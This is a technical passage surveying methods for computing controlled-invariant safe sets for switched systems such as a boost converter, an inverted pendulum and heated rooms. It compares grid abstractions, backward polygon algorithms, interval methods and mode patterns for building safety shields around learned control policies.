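Fribourg and colleagues tried the method on their box, $[3, 3.4] \times [1.5, 1.8]$, with a period of 0.5 and $\eta = 1/40$. They looked for cycles in the graph, because a cycle gives a pattern that the controller can repeat without measuring the state. One cycle gave the pattern 1-2-1-2-1-2-1-2-1-2-2. On the grid, this pattern keeps the state in the box forever, but when they simulated the real converter from $(3.0, 1.79)$, the state went far outside the box.

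The failure comes from rounding the voltage to the grid. Near the middle of the box, one period changes the voltage by about 0.011. On a grid with a spacing of 1/40 or more, this is less than half a grid step, so rounding returns the voltage to its previous value every time. The real voltage does change, and with six of every eleven periods in mode 2, the average current settles near 2.87, below the box's lower limit of 3.

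This result is consistent with the theorem. Fribourg and colleagues give $\varepsilon$ as 3.0 in their text and 2.6 in a caption, and Fribourg also uses 2.6 for a coarse grid in the 2013 slides. With $\varepsilon = 2.6$, the theorem guarantees only that the current stays between 0.4 and 6 and the voltage between −1.1 and 4.4. To guarantee that the state stays in the box itself, the designer would first have to shrink the box by $\varepsilon$ on every side. The box is only 0.4 wide and 0.3 high, so nothing would be left of it if $\varepsilon$ exceeded 0.15.

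Fribourg's second grid is a hundred times finer, with 642,001 states, and achieves $\varepsilon = 0.026$. A margin of this size would shrink the box to 0.348 by 0.248, which leaves enough room to look for a controller. Fribourg lists the number of grid points as the method's main drawback. Fribourg and colleagues also control the converter in this box without a grid, by computing with polygons in the continuous state space.

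### How much freedom the grid takes away

The designer of a shield also needs to know how many safe modes the grid has ruled out. Girard's theorem answers this by comparing controllers for safe sets of slightly different sizes. Let $S$ be the safe set, and let $\mathcal{C}_{lower}$ be the controller from the four steps above. Repeating steps 3 and 4 with a safe set *enlarged* by $\varepsilon$ gives a second controller, $\mathcal{C}_{upper}$. If $\mathcal{C}^*(\cdot)$ stands for the most permissive safety controller of the real system for a given safe set, then

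$$\mathcal{C}^*(S \text{ shrunk by } 2\varepsilon) \;\preceq\; \mathcal{C}_{lower} \;\preceq\; \mathcal{C}^*(S) \;\preceq\; \mathcal{C}_{upper} \;\preceq\; \mathcal{C}^*(S \text{ enlarged by } 2\varepsilon),$$

where $\preceq$ means that the controller on the right is at least as permissive as the one on the left.

The second relation includes the safety guarantee. To prove the guarantee, suppose $\mathcal{C}_{lower}$ allows mode $p$ in $x$. Then some grid point $q$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ allows $p$ too. Since $q$ lies in the shrunken safe set, $x$ lies in $S$. After the step, the real state is within $\varepsilon$ of the new grid point. That grid point also has an allowed mode, so the real state has one too, and the controller never runs out of allowed modes.

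The two computable controllers sort every pair of state and mode into one of three groups:

- If $\mathcal{C}_{lower}$ allows the mode, it is safe.
- If $\mathcal{C}_{upper}$ refuses the mode, no safety controller could allow it.
- If only $\mathcal{C}_{upper}$ allows the mode, the grid is too coarse to decide.

A shield that follows $\mathcal{C}_{lower}$ can be needlessly strict only in the third group, so the designer can measure the largest possible loss of freedom without knowing $K$.

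Girard applied this to the converter with a period of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

| Controller | Safe set used on the grid | Grid states | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{C}_{lower}$ | $[1.15, 1.55] \times [5.45, 5.85]$ | 169,744 | 2 |
| $\mathcal{C}_{upper}$ | $[1.05, 1.65] \times [5.35, 5.95]$ | 383,161 | 4 |

The first grid has 412 points along each axis, spaced about 0.001 apart. The fixed-point algorithm takes very few passes, so the amount of computation depends mostly on the size of the grid. A third state variable at the same resolution would raise the number of states from 169,744 to about 70 million.

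The theorem guarantees, before any computation, that $\mathcal{C}_{lower}$ allows everything that the most permissive controller for the smaller box $[1.2, 1.5] \times [5.5, 5.8]$ allows. This box has 36% of the original's area. Comparing $\mathcal{C}_{lower}$ with $\mathcal{C}_{upper}$ can give a much better bound, but Girard only plots the two controllers and does not report the size of the undecided region. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, both controllers approach the most permissive controller for the original box, provided that small changes to the safe set change that controller only slightly.

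In many states of the converter, $\mathcal{C}_{lower}$ allows both modes. Girard's simulation uses a lazy rule that keeps the current mode as long as $\mathcal{C}_{lower}$ allows it. A learned policy could choose the mode instead, for example to reduce output voltage ripple. The states in which $\mathcal{C}_{lower}$ allows at least one mode form a controlled-invariant set $V$. A shield that applies the per-step rule to $V$ accepts every mode that $\mathcal{C}_{lower}$ allows, and perhaps others, because it checks only whether the next state lies in $V$.

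The lazy rule could also serve as a fallback controller. Unlike a fallback that holds one mode, it keeps the converter safe from any starting state in $V$. If the shield uses $V$ as this fallback's invariant set, the fallback rule accepts exactly the same proposals as the per-step rule. Choosing the mode afresh in each step therefore improves on a poor fallback, but not on one derived from $V$.

### Faster lookups and uneven grids

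Step 4 can be slow at run time. In Girard's converter example, about 8,000 grid points lie within $\varepsilon$ of any given state, and the controller may have to search all of them before it refuses a mode. *Low-Complexity Quantized Switching Controllers using Approximate Bisimulation* (Girard, 2012) moves this search to the design stage. The controller rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point and looks up the allowed modes in a table. The proof has to account for the additional rounding, so the same precision generally requires a finer grid.

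Girard tested this on a model of two rooms, where one heater had to keep both rooms between 20 and 22 degrees. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the table had about a million entries. Girard then compressed it into a decision tree with 27 nodes by keeping one safe mode per state, chosen so that large regions share the same mode.

The tree works well as a controller but poorly as a shield, because it no longer contains the other safe modes and so can't be used to check whether a different mode proposed by the learned policy is safe. It also assigns a mode to states from which safety is impossible, since those entries don't matter to a controller that starts in a safe state. A designer could use the tree as a compact fallback but would still need a description of the safe region to know when to engage it.

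Another way to save memory is to use a fine grid only where the system must switch quickly. Short sampling periods require fine grids because trajectories have less time to converge in each period. For the converter, $\varepsilon$ is about 73 times $\eta$ in Girard's example, which has a period of 1, and 147 times $\eta$ in Fribourg's, which has a period of 0.5. Halving the period therefore requires about four times as many grid points for the same $\varepsilon$.

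*Safety Controller Synthesis for Incrementally Stable Switched Systems Using Multiscale Symbolic Models* (Girard, Gössler and Mouelhi, 2016) lets the controller choose a duration along with each mode. The longest duration is $\tau$, and the others are $\tau/2$, $\tau/4$ and so on. Halving the duration also halves the grid spacing, and only short steps can reach the finer grid points. The algorithm considers short steps only where no longer step is safe, which happens mainly near the edge of the safe set, and it generates grid points as it needs them. The paper reports drastic reductions in computation compared with a uniform grid. The model also includes the path between sampling instants, so the algorithm detects brief violations during a long step.

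This approach suits a controller meant to switch rarely. A learned policy may switch quickly in the middle of the safe set, where the algorithm has not examined short steps. A shield based on the algorithm's result would have to block those steps even if they were harmless.

In *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems*, Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues (2025) let the permitted error vary across the state space. In one of their examples, the state doubles in each step and the model covers the interval from 1 to 16. A uniform error of 0.5 requires 32 abstract states, but eight are enough if the permitted error increases from 0.5 at the lower end of the interval to 3 at the state 13. The example also shows that incremental stability is not always necessary. Differences between paths double in each step, but every path leaves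 the interval within a few steps, before the errors can grow much.

Their algorithm groups sampled states into cells, proposes an error bound for each cell and uses a logic solver to search for a counterexample. It splits cells where no valid bound exists. For a stable linear system, it achieved a smaller error with 171 states than a uniform grid did with 400. On another linear system, it needed 1,431 states for an error of 0.1, while an older multi-resolution method by Tazaki and colleagues needed 491. The older method took 148 seconds, compared with 93 for the new algorithm.

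The theory of Coppola and colleagues so far covers only systems without a choice of mode, so it cannot produce a shield's list of safe modes. Its existence proof also normally can't be used to verify a fixed fallback, even though a converter under a fixed switching rule has no choice of mode. The proof requires the next state to depend continuously on the current one, and a rule that changes mode at a boundary normally makes the next state jump there.

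Some systems have an exact finite model. In *Finite Bisimulations for Switched Linear Systems*, Aydin Gol, Ding and colleagues (2012) divide the state space into polygons, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, so that each mode takes all states in one cell to the same next cell. They assume that all modes converge to a common rest point, and they leave out a region around it because the division would never end there. Their method does not apply to the converter, whose two modes have different rest points.

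### Grids without incremental stability

Many systems that need a shield, such as a balancing robot, are not incrementally stable. A designer can still use a grid if each cell stands for all the states inside it and the model includes every cell that the system could enter next. *Feedback refinement relations* formalize this idea. As *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) defines them, every mode available in a cell must be available in each of its states, and every step of the real system from those states must lead to one of the cell's listed successors.

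The controller then needs to know only which cell the state is in. *Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers* (2017) describes this simple way of transferring the controller from the finite model to the real system as the main attraction of the approach. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) proves that the conditions are both necessary and sufficient for transferring controllers this way. If a relation violates them, some controller that works on the finite model will behave differently on the real system.

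The one-dimensional example, $x_{\text{next}} = 1.2x + u$, shows how this works for an unstable system. We divide the safe set from −8 to 8 into cells of equal width, each including its lower end but not its upper end. A cell survives a pass of the fixed-point algorithm if some mode sends the whole cell into the surviving set. With cells 0.5 wide, the first six passes lower the upper bound from 8 to 5, one cell at a time. The seventh pass removes nothing, so the algorithm finishes, which it never does on the continuous state space.

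| Cell width | Cells in the safe set | Set found | Upper limit for $u = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | $[-4, 4)$ | 2 |
| 0.5 | 32 | $[-5, 5)$ | 3 |
| 0.1 | 160 | $[-5, 5)$ | 3.3 |

Even with eight cells, the grid gives a set twice as wide as the fallback's $[-2, 2]$ and allows the strong push $u = 1$ at states up to 2, compared with 0.83 under the fallback rule. The exact limit for this push is 3.33. The grid's limit is lower because its cells are wide and a mode must be safe for every state in a cell.

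The converter is harder because its voltage changes slowly. In Fribourg's box, with cells 1/40 high and a period of 0.5, mode 1 would push some states in the lowest row out of the box, so only mode 2 is possible there. Mode 2 raises the voltage by at most 0.0135 and lowers the current by about 0.11, so the lowest states of a cell may stay in the same row. In the finite model, the system can therefore remain in the lowest row until its current drops below 3, and the algorithm removes the entire row. The next row then becomes the lowest and is removed for the same reason, and this repeats until no cells remain.

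This coarse model is useless but harmless because it returns no controller. By contrast, the cycle that Fribourg and colleagues found looked safe on the grid but failed in simulation. An approximate bisimulation is safe only if the designer respects the margin $\varepsilon$, whereas a feedback refinement relation already includes the uncertainty in the list of successors.

The designer gives up the upper bound on lost freedom, because the finite model yields a safe controller but no second controller that shows how much more the best one might allow. Girard makes a similar point about earlier work based on alternating simulation relations, a broader class that includes feedback refinement relations. That work gives upper and lower bounds on the time a system needs to reach a target, but no indication that a finer grid would bring these bounds arbitrarily close to the true value.

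The remedies for grid size partly apply here. Coppola and colleagues cite work that combines grids of several scales with feedback refinement relations, for systems with a known limit on how fast two nearby states can move apart. That limit replaces incremental stability because it bounds how large the image of a cell can become in one step. If the limit is loose, each cell has many possible successors and the shield becomes stricter. Computing a shield by simulation doesn't require such a limit, because it follows sample points from each cell, but the samples can miss a successor.

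## The same converter controlled on its continuous state space

The direct method avoids the grid's rounding errors by running the fixed-point algorithm on regions of the continuous state space, such as polygons. *Effective Synthesis of Switching Controllers for Linear Systems* (Asarin, Bournez and colleagues, 2000) proposed this approach to compute when a controller should change mode so that it avoids a set of bad states. Fribourg and colleagues simplified it for sampled switched systems and tested it on the box where their coarse grid had failed, $S = [3, 3.4] \times [1.5, 1.8]$.

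### The backward algorithm

The algorithm stores a region $G_i$ for each mode $i$ and a set $U$ of states to avoid. The set $\mathrm{Pre}_i(U)$ contains the states from which mode $i$ leads into $U$ within one period.

1. Set every $G_i$ to the whole box $S$, and set $U$ to everything outside $S$.
2. For each mode $i$, remove $\mathrm{Pre}_i(U)$ from $G_i$.
3. Let the new $U$ be the states of $S$ that lie in none of the regions $G_i$. No mode can save the system from these states.
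4. Stop if $U$ is the same as before. Otherwise, return to step 2.

This is the fixed-point algorithm for the maximal controlled-invariant set $K$, except that it also records which modes work in which states. If it stops, the union of the regions $G_i$ is $K$, and each $G_i$ contains exactly the states in which the per-step rule for $K$ accepts mode $i$. So when the learned policy proposes mode $i$, a shield only has to check whether the current state lies in $G_i$.

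To see why this is safe, let $x$ be a state in $G_i$ and $y$ the state that mode $i$ leads to. The first pass removed every $x$ for which $y$ is outside $S$, so $y$ is in $S$. If $y$ were in none of the regions, it would belong to $U$, and the last pass would have removed $x$ from $G_i$. So $y$ lies in at least one region, and the system has a safe mode there too.

The proof by Fribourg and colleagues covers this case, in which the system follows mode $i$ from a state in $G_i$. Their printed theorem makes the stronger claim that every mode keeps every state of the output set inside that set. The converter is a counterexample, because mode 1 takes a current of 3.4 to 3.54, which is outside the box. If the stronger claim were true, a shield would never have to refuse anything. Only the weaker claim holds for the converter, and it is enough for a shield. Some systems do have sets that every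 permitted switching sequence preserves, and Athanasopoulos and colleagues compute such sets for stable systems.

### How much of the box survives

In one period of 0.5, mode 1 raises the current by about 0.14 and lowers the voltage by 0.011 to 0.013. Mode 2 lowers the current by 0.11 to 0.16 and raises the voltage by 0.008 to 0.013. Mode 1 is therefore unsafe when the current is above 3.261 or the voltage is below 1.511. Mode 2 is unsafe when the voltage is above about 1.79 or the current is below a threshold of about 3.11 to 3.16 that depends on the voltage.

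Two corners of the box fail both tests. In the lower left corner, mode 1 would let the voltage fall below 1.5, and mode 2 would let the current fall below 3. In the upper right corner, mode 1 would push the current above 3.4, and mode 2 would push the voltage above 1.8. The two corners make up about 2.3% of the box, calculated from the vertices that Fribourg and colleagues print. The converter equations give the following division of the whole box.

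| Modes that keep the converter safe | Share of the box |
|---|---|
| Both | 29% |
| Only mode 1 | 34% |
| Only mode 2 | 35% |
| Neither | 2% |

The second pass removes nothing, because any mode that keeps a remaining state in the box also keeps it out of both corners. Mode 1 raises the current beyond the lower left corner and lowers the voltage below the upper right one. Mode 2 can be used only from currents above 3.11, where it raises the voltage just above the lower left corner and lowers the current too much to reach the upper right one. The algorithm therefore stops, and $K$ is the remaining 97.7% of the box.

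If the fallback controller holds one mode, the converter leaves the box from every starting state, by the third period in mode 1 and by the fourth in mode 2, because both modes' resting points lie outside the box. A controller that chooses the mode each period keeps the converter safe from nearly every state in the box.

The policy still has a real choice between modes in only 29% of the box. At a current of 3.2 and a voltage of 1.65, for example, the shield accepts both modes. If the policy picks mode 1, the current rises to 3.34, where only mode 2 is safe, and mode 2 then brings it back to 3.20. Near the middle of the box, the policy can therefore choose in about every second period. A different shield could not safely allow more, because the box is only about three steps wide.

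### Between sampling instants

The algorithm checks the state only at sampling instants, so the system may briefly leave the box between them. Fribourg and colleagues accept this, arguing that a short sampling period allows only a small deviation. Asarin and colleagues required the system to remain in the safe set at all times, which is a harder problem.

The one-cell converter makes no such excursions. In this box, each mode moves the current in one direction and the voltage in one direction, so a path that starts and ends in the box can't leave it in between. Fribourg and colleagues' simulation from $(3.01, 1.79)$ stayed in the box throughout.

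For other systems, a designer can add a margin. If the state moves at a speed of at most $L$, every point on the path between two consecutive samples lies within $L\tau/2$ of one of them. Shrinking the safe set by $L\tau/2$ on every side before running the algorithm therefore keeps the whole path inside the original safe set. This can be wasteful. For the converter's current, it would remove about 0.08 from each side of a range only 0.4 wide.

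### A converter with three cells

Fribourg and colleagues also applied both methods to a larger converter that the SATIE laboratory in Cachan built for the automotive industry. This converter has three switching cells, and its state consists of three currents and the output voltage. Each cell has a switch that can be open or closed, which gives $2^3 = 8$ modes.

For the indirect method, Fribourg and colleagues used the box $[5.3, 5.9]^3 \times [15.5, 16.5]$ and a grid with $\eta = 1/5$. Building the graph took less than two minutes, and its cycles gave several patterns of modes. In simulation, the converter left the box under every pattern they tried. It stayed within the guaranteed distance $\varepsilon = 21.6$ of the box, but this only keeps the currents between −16.3 and 27.5, which they call far too coarse for a realistic guarantee.

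A finer grid would help, but $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.3 to leave any room inside a range that is 0.6 wide. Since $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\eta$, the grid would need to be at least 72 times finer in each of the four dimensions, which means about 27 million times as many points.

With the direct method, Fribourg and colleagues found a controllable set inside $[4, 7]^3 \times [15, 17]$, and a simulation from $(5, 5, 5, 16)$ stayed in this box. The result shows that the direct method can handle four variables and eight modes. It can't be compared fairly with the first test, because this box has 250 times the volume, and keeping a system inside a larger box is usually easier. Fribourg and colleagues also don't report how much of the box the set covers, so the result doesn't show how much freedom a learned policy would have.

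They then assumed that the switch of cell 1 was stuck open, which leaves four of the eight modes. The direct method still found a switching rule, but the indirect method did not. The paper omits the details of this test, including the box and the grid, so the indirect method may have failed only because its grid was too coarse.

A switch can also get stuck while the shield is running. Removing modes can only shrink the maximal controlled-invariant set, so the converter may be in a state that was safe with eight modes but isn't safe with four. A designer can prepare for a failure of cell 1 by computing the set for the four remaining modes in advance and using it from the start. The shield would accept any of the eight modes as long as the next state lies in this smaller set. If the switch then sticks at a sampling instant, the remaining modes can still keep the converter safe.

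### What the direct method costs

Fribourg and colleagues can't guarantee that their algorithm stops. It stopped quickly for the one-cell converter but would run forever on the one-dimensional example. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) studies a related iteration for systems in which the controller has no choice of mode. It proves that the iteration reaches the maximal set after finitely many passes exactly when some pass removes nothing. This test shows when the computation has finished, but does not predict how many passes are needed.

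*Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) considers finite sets of states, on which the iteration always ends. In monotone systems, where a smaller state leads to a smaller next state, every set in the sequence that contains a state also contains all smaller safe states. The converter is not monotone, because in mode 2 a higher current raises the voltage while a higher voltage lowers the current.

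The second difficulty is the geometric computation. Finding the predecessors of a single convex polygon under one mode is easy, since the algorithm only has to run the mode backwards from each vertex. But it also has to compute unions and complements of polygons and test whether two such sets are equal, and these operations require far more computation as the numbers of pieces and dimensions grow.

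Asarin and colleagues, and later Fribourg and colleagues, suggest approximating the regions by unions of small cubes. To stay safe, the algorithm must keep only cubes that lie entirely inside a region, which makes the final set smaller. With squares of side 1/40, the algorithm removes the converter's whole box row by row, as in the earlier finite model, whereas exact polygons keep 97.7% of the box.

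The controller also has to measure the state and choose a mode in every period, whereas a pattern from the indirect method can run without measurements. This is a minor drawback for a shield, which has to check the learned policy's choice in every period anyway.

### Boxes that adapt to the system

The squares in this example fail because they are too large near the edges of the box. A uniform grid of smaller squares would waste memory in the middle, where they are unnecessary. Li and Liu (2016), in *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems*, instead start with one large box and split it only where necessary. Their method also works for nonlinear modes, for which the set of predecessors of a polygon need not be a polygon.

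For each box and mode, interval arithmetic gives a second box that contains every possible next state. If this second box lies inside the current set for some mode, the algorithm keeps the first box and records the mode. If the second box lies outside the current set for every mode, the algorithm discards the first box. Otherwise, it cuts the first box in half and tests both halves, until the pieces are narrower than a chosen precision $\varepsilon$.

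The designer can then either drop the undecided pieces after every pass, which gives a set inside $K$, or keep them, which gives a set that contains $K$. Both computations end, because a bounded region contains only finitely many boxes of the smallest size. If the inner set isn't empty, it is controlled-invariant, and a shield can use it. The outer set shows how much freedom the shield might be missing. The second controller in Girard's grid method does the same, but that method requires incremental stability. In a nonlinear example with a single mode, the inner set covered 94.9% of the outer set's area at $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and 97.9% at $\varepsilon = 0.004$.

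The inner set can be empty even when a controlled-invariant set exists. Li and Liu therefore define a robustness margin $r$. A set has margin $r$ if every state in it has a mode that leads to a point inside the set and at least $r$ from its boundary. If no mode increases the distance between two states by more than a factor of $\rho$, and $\rho\varepsilon \le r$, then the computed set contains every controlled-invariant set with margin $r$. If a system only rotates the state around the origin, every disc centred at the origin is invariant but has no positive margin, and the algorithm returns an empty set at any precision.

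The converter has a margin. Li and Liu tested their method on it with a period of 0.5 and the box $[1.15, 1.55] \times [1.09, 1.17]$. This is the shrunken box from Girard's example with the voltages divided by five, which supports the explanation that the two versions of the model differ by this factor. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\rho$ about 1.16, the set they computed contains every controlled-invariant set with a margin of at least 0.0012.

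The computation took 43.9 seconds in Matlab. Two grid-based tools, Pessoa and SCOTS, had taken about 544 and 94 seconds on a faster processor. CoSyMA, which uses grids at several scales, took 8.3 seconds for the synthesis, so the direct method is not always faster.

Li and Liu found a much greater difference for an inverted pendulum on a cart, which is unstable and so has no approximate bisimulation of the kind Girard uses. They compared their method with a uniform grid that records all possible successors of each cell. They used two target regions, one centred on the upright position and one in which the pendulum leans by 0.10 to 0.17 radians.

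| Target region | Method and precision | Cells | Share of region kept | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | Grid, 0.004 | 125 | 0% | not given |
| Upright | Grid, 0.001 | 1,881 | 2.8% | 41.1 s |
| Upright | Intervals, 0.001 | 156 | 99.2% | 1.9 s |
| Leaning | Grid, 0.0005 | 5,421 | 0% | not given |
| Leaning | Intervals, 0.001 | 187 | 99.1% | 2.3 s |

Li and Liu attribute the grid's failure to a loose bound on how far two nearby states can move apart, which adds successor states that the real pendulum never reaches. A tighter bound might have improved the grid's results, but a shield based on the 2.8% set would block almost every safe action a learned policy could take near the upright position, only because of how the designer computed the set.

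The interval method is suited to systems with few variables. In the worst case, it splits a region of width $w$ in each of $n$ variables into $(w/\varepsilon + 1)^n$ boxes, where $\varepsilon$ is the precision. For a width of 0.4 and a precision of 0.001, this is about 161,000 boxes with two variables and 26 billion with four.

*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) extends the interval approach to machines whose model is partly a neural network. Engineers use such models when the physical equations leave out effects that are hard to derive. Here the controller chooses a continuous input instead of a mode, so the algorithm cannot try every option.

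Ye and colleagues bound the next state by a box whose edges depend linearly on the input. As the input varies, whether this box fits into the current set can change only when one of its edges crosses the edge of a box in that set. These crossings divide the inputs into finitely many regions, and the algorithm needs to test only one input from each. For a given box of states, it can then treat these test inputs like modes. The algorithm can test each box independently, so it runs many tests in parallel on a graphics processor. Their proof applies to the model, including its neural network, so a shield built this way is only as reliable as that network's description of the machine.

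*Certifying Set Attractivity for Discrete-Time Uncertain Nonlinear Switched Systems* (2025) grows a set from inside, whereas all these methods shrink one from outside. Every state in the starting set must have one mode that keeps the next state in the set under all disturbances. If the modes can also contract the starting set, each new set contains the previous one in its interior, and a shield can use any of them.

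### Sets without an explicit shape

In high dimensions, even writing down a controlled-invariant set may take too many boxes or polygons. A shield does not need a full description, because it only has to check whether a given state belongs to the set. *Implicit Invariant Sets for High-Dimensional Switched Affine Systems* (Wintenberg and Ozay, 2020) describes the set indirectly, as all the states for which a certain linear program has a solution.

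The method starts with a simple region, such as a box around the desired operating point, from which a controller can return to the same region in exactly $N$ steps. The system may leave the region on the way, as long as it respects the safety limits. The states that can reach the region in exactly $t$ steps, for some $t$ from 1 to $N$, form an invariant set, because a state in the region can return in $N$ steps and any other state in the set can move one step closer. To check whether a state belongs to the set, a solver searches for a suitable controller among those that respond linearly to the initial state and the disturbances.

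Wintenberg and Ozay tested this on groups of drones that try to fly at the same altitude. With 14 drones, which give 28 state variables, constructing the starting region took 10,446 seconds (almost three hours) and a membership test took 671 seconds. For six drones with a changing communication network, the average test took 1.93 seconds. These times might be acceptable for heating systems that change slowly, but a power converter would leave its safe set long before the test finished.

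Their controller also differs in that it chooses a continuous input, while the environment chooses the mode, for instance when a communication link between two drones fails. A state is therefore safe only if the controller can cope with every possible mode, whereas a shield for the converter needs just one mode that works.

Wintenberg and Ozay can replace an invariant set with its convex hull, which is still invariant in their setting, but when the controller chooses the mode, the hull may contain unsafe states. In the earlier example with modes that take $(x, y)$ to $(2y, 0)$ or $(0, 2x)$, the maximal set is a cross inside a square. Its convex hull contains $(0.75, 0.75)$, from which both modes leave the square. Their method therefore can't produce a shield for the converter without changes.

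For linear systems without modes, *Controlled invariant sets* (Anevlavis, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for an implicit set, which removes the need for repeated passes. It also proves that the method is complete when there are no disturbances.

### Safety at every moment

Kamali, Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2025), in *Synthesizing Min-Max Control Barrier Functions For Switched Affine Systems*, address the time between sampling instants by working in continuous time. As in the converter, each mode has its own linear differential equation and the controller chooses the mode. They look for a barrier function $B$, which is positive in all unsafe states and at most zero in the region that the controller should never leave. It is the largest of a few linear pieces:

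$$B(x) = \max_i\,(c_i \cdot x - d_i).$$

In every state with $B(x) \le 0$, there must be a mode $p$ that satisfies the following condition for every piece $i$ that attains the maximum:

$$c_i \cdot (A_p x + b_p) < -\lambda\,(c_i \cdot x - d_i).$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which mode $p$ changes the piece. With $\lambda > 0$, $B$ may rise towards zero, but the limit on how fast it can rise shrinks as it gets closer. Therefore $B(x(t)) \le e^{-\lambda t} B(x(0))$, so a system that starts in the region never leaves it.

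To find the coefficients $c_i$ and $d_i$, the algorithm proposes candidate values and a solver looks for a state where they violate the conditions. If the solver finds one, the search branches over each combination of a mode that might satisfy the conditions at that state and a piece that might attain the maximum there. The number of steps can grow exponentially with the square of the number of pieces.

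Kamali and colleagues therefore use only two pieces at a time. They pick random safe states, try to find a barrier function for each, and take the union of the resulting regions. In an example with two variables and three modes, where the controller had to keep the state out of a square, they combined 22 barrier functions. Half of these used the minimum of the linear pieces instead of the maximum. The union is controlled-invariant for the same reason as in discrete time.

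The guarantee assumes that the controller can change the mode at any moment. In a sampled converter, the controller can change it only at sampling instants, and the state may leave the region before the next one. To use such a region in a sampled shield, the designer would have to add a margin for the distance the state can travel in one sampling period.

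## Heating and power circuits controlled by repeated patterns of modes

The backward algorithm looks for every state from which the converter can stay safe. A designer may need only a small operating region to which the system keeps returning and a limit on how far it strays in between. The tool *MINIMATOR* finds controllers of this kind by following sets of states forward through patterns of modes. *Finite controlled invariants for sampled switched systems* (Fribourg, Kühne and Soulat, 2014) applies the method to industrial power circuits.

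### Returning to a box

Fribourg (2017), in *Euler's method applied to the control of switched systems*, calls the operating region the recurrence set $R$ and the larger region around it the safety set $S$. Both are boxes. This $R$ is different from a fallback's recoverable region, which has the same letter. A controller solves the problem if, from every state in $R$, the system keeps returning to $R$ and never leaves $S$.

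1. Search for one pattern of at most $K$ modes that brings every state of $R$ back into $R$ without leaving $S$ on the way.
2. If there is none, halve the box along every axis, which gives $2^n$ pieces for $n$ state variables, and search for a pattern for each piece.
3. Cut the pieces that still have no pattern, and continue until every piece has one or the cutting reaches a depth limit $d$.

At run time, the controller measures the state, finds the piece that contains it and applies that piece's whole pattern. The system is then back in $R$, so the controller measures again and starts the next pattern.

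For linear modes, following a piece forwards is easy because the algorithm can compute the image of a box exactly, as a slanted box. It never has to form the unions and complements that require so much computation in the backward method. Fribourg also points out that if a mode pulls states together, running it backwards drives them apart and enlarges any numerical error.

### The converter's patterns

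In the 2013 slides, Fribourg applies the method to the boost converter with $R = [1.75, 2] \times [1.14, 1.18]$, where the first range is the current and the second the voltage. Two rounds of cutting divide $R$ into 16 pieces. One piece has the pattern 1-1-2-2-2-1-2-1-2-2-2, another has 1-1-2-2-2, and two have 1-2-2. The converter stays in $S = [1.7, 2.05] \times [1.1, 1.2]$ while following these patterns.

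The source voltage must be lower here than in the earlier converter examples, where it was 1. At 1, with the other constants unchanged, the source would supply more power everywhere in $S$ than the load and the resistances consume, so the stored energy would rise until the converter left $S$. A voltage of about 0.8 balances supply and consumption in the middle of $R$. With this value, the converter equations give the following path for the pattern 1-2-2.

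| Step | Current | Voltage | Inside $R$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.900 | 1.160 | yes |
| After mode 1 | 2.017 | 1.152 | no |
| After mode 2 | 1.941 | 1.158 | yes |
| After mode 2 | 1.864 | 1.163 | yes |

This state returns to $R$ after two periods, but a pattern has to work for every state in its piece, and some pieces need eleven periods.

### Why the converter settles into a cycle

Once each piece has its pattern, the controller has no choices left. Applying the right pattern to every state of $R$ gives a new set inside $R$, applying the patterns again gives a set inside that one, and so on. These nested sets shrink towards a limit $R^*$. Fribourg proves that $R^*$ consists of one or more cycles if three conditions hold:

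- **Decomposition:** every piece has a pattern that leads back into $R$.
- **Separation:** after some number $N$ of rounds, the remaining set no longer touches the borders between pieces.
- **Contraction:** going once around a cycle of regions brings every state closer to a fixed point.

After separation, each connected part of the remaining set lies inside a single piece, so all its states receive the same pattern of modes and move into one other part. There are finitely many parts, so each part's path eventually repeats. Contraction then shrinks the repeating parts to points. For the converter, separation takes 93 rounds and leaves four small polygons. For a system of two connected water tanks, it takes eight rounds and leaves 29 polygons.

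Power engineers usually describe a converter by an average model, which includes only the share of time that the switch spends in each position. This model predicts a single resting point, but the real circuit never settles there. The cycle shows the ripple in current and voltage and how it depends on the order of the modes.

According to Fribourg, the grid method computes the maximal invariant subset of the given box, while the pattern method computes the minimal one, $R^*$. "Minimal" is relative to the fixed rule that the patterns define, whereas the maximal set allows for every possible rule. The term is also slightly loose, because if $R^*$ contains several cycles, each cycle is itself a smaller invariant set.

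### Letting a learned policy in

Fribourg's controllers run alone, so any use of them in a shield is an inference from the method. The minimal set would make a poor boundary for a shield because a policy confined to a cycle could only follow it. The box $R$ gives the policy more room, but the proof covers only the moments when a pattern ends. In slides for a 2017 talk with the same title as the paper on Euler's method, Fribourg notes that the controller updates its plan only after the whole pattern. Model predictive control, a common method that also plans several steps ahead, updates its plan at every step.

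Suppose a learned policy interrupts the pattern above after the first step, at a current of 2.017, and proposes mode 1 again. The current would rise to 2.13, which is outside $S$. The controller's table would not help judge this proposal, because the state lies in none of the 16 pieces. A shield that waited for each pattern to end could consult the policy only once every three periods under 1-2-2, and once every eleven under the longest pattern.

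A designer can let the policy choose a mode at every step by also storing the intermediate sets. Let $W$ be the union of all pieces and all the sets that their patterns pass through. From a state in an intermediate set, the next mode of the pattern leads to the next intermediate set or back to $R$. Every state in $W$ therefore has a mode that leads into $W$, so $W$ is controlled-invariant. The shield can apply the per-step rule to $W$, and if it rejects the policy's mode, it continues the current state's pattern.

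The box $S$ can't replace $W$ in this rule. $S$ encloses all the intermediate sets, but it also contains states that no pattern visits, and the proof doesn't show that the converter can recover from them.

### Two heated rooms

If every pattern consists of a single mode, there are no intermediate sets and $R$ itself is controlled-invariant. Fribourg uses an example where this happens, a two-room apartment with a heater in each room. The temperatures follow

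$$\dot T_1 = 0.05\,(T_2 - T_1) + 0.005\,(10 - T_1) + 0.0083\, j_1\,(35 - T_1),$$

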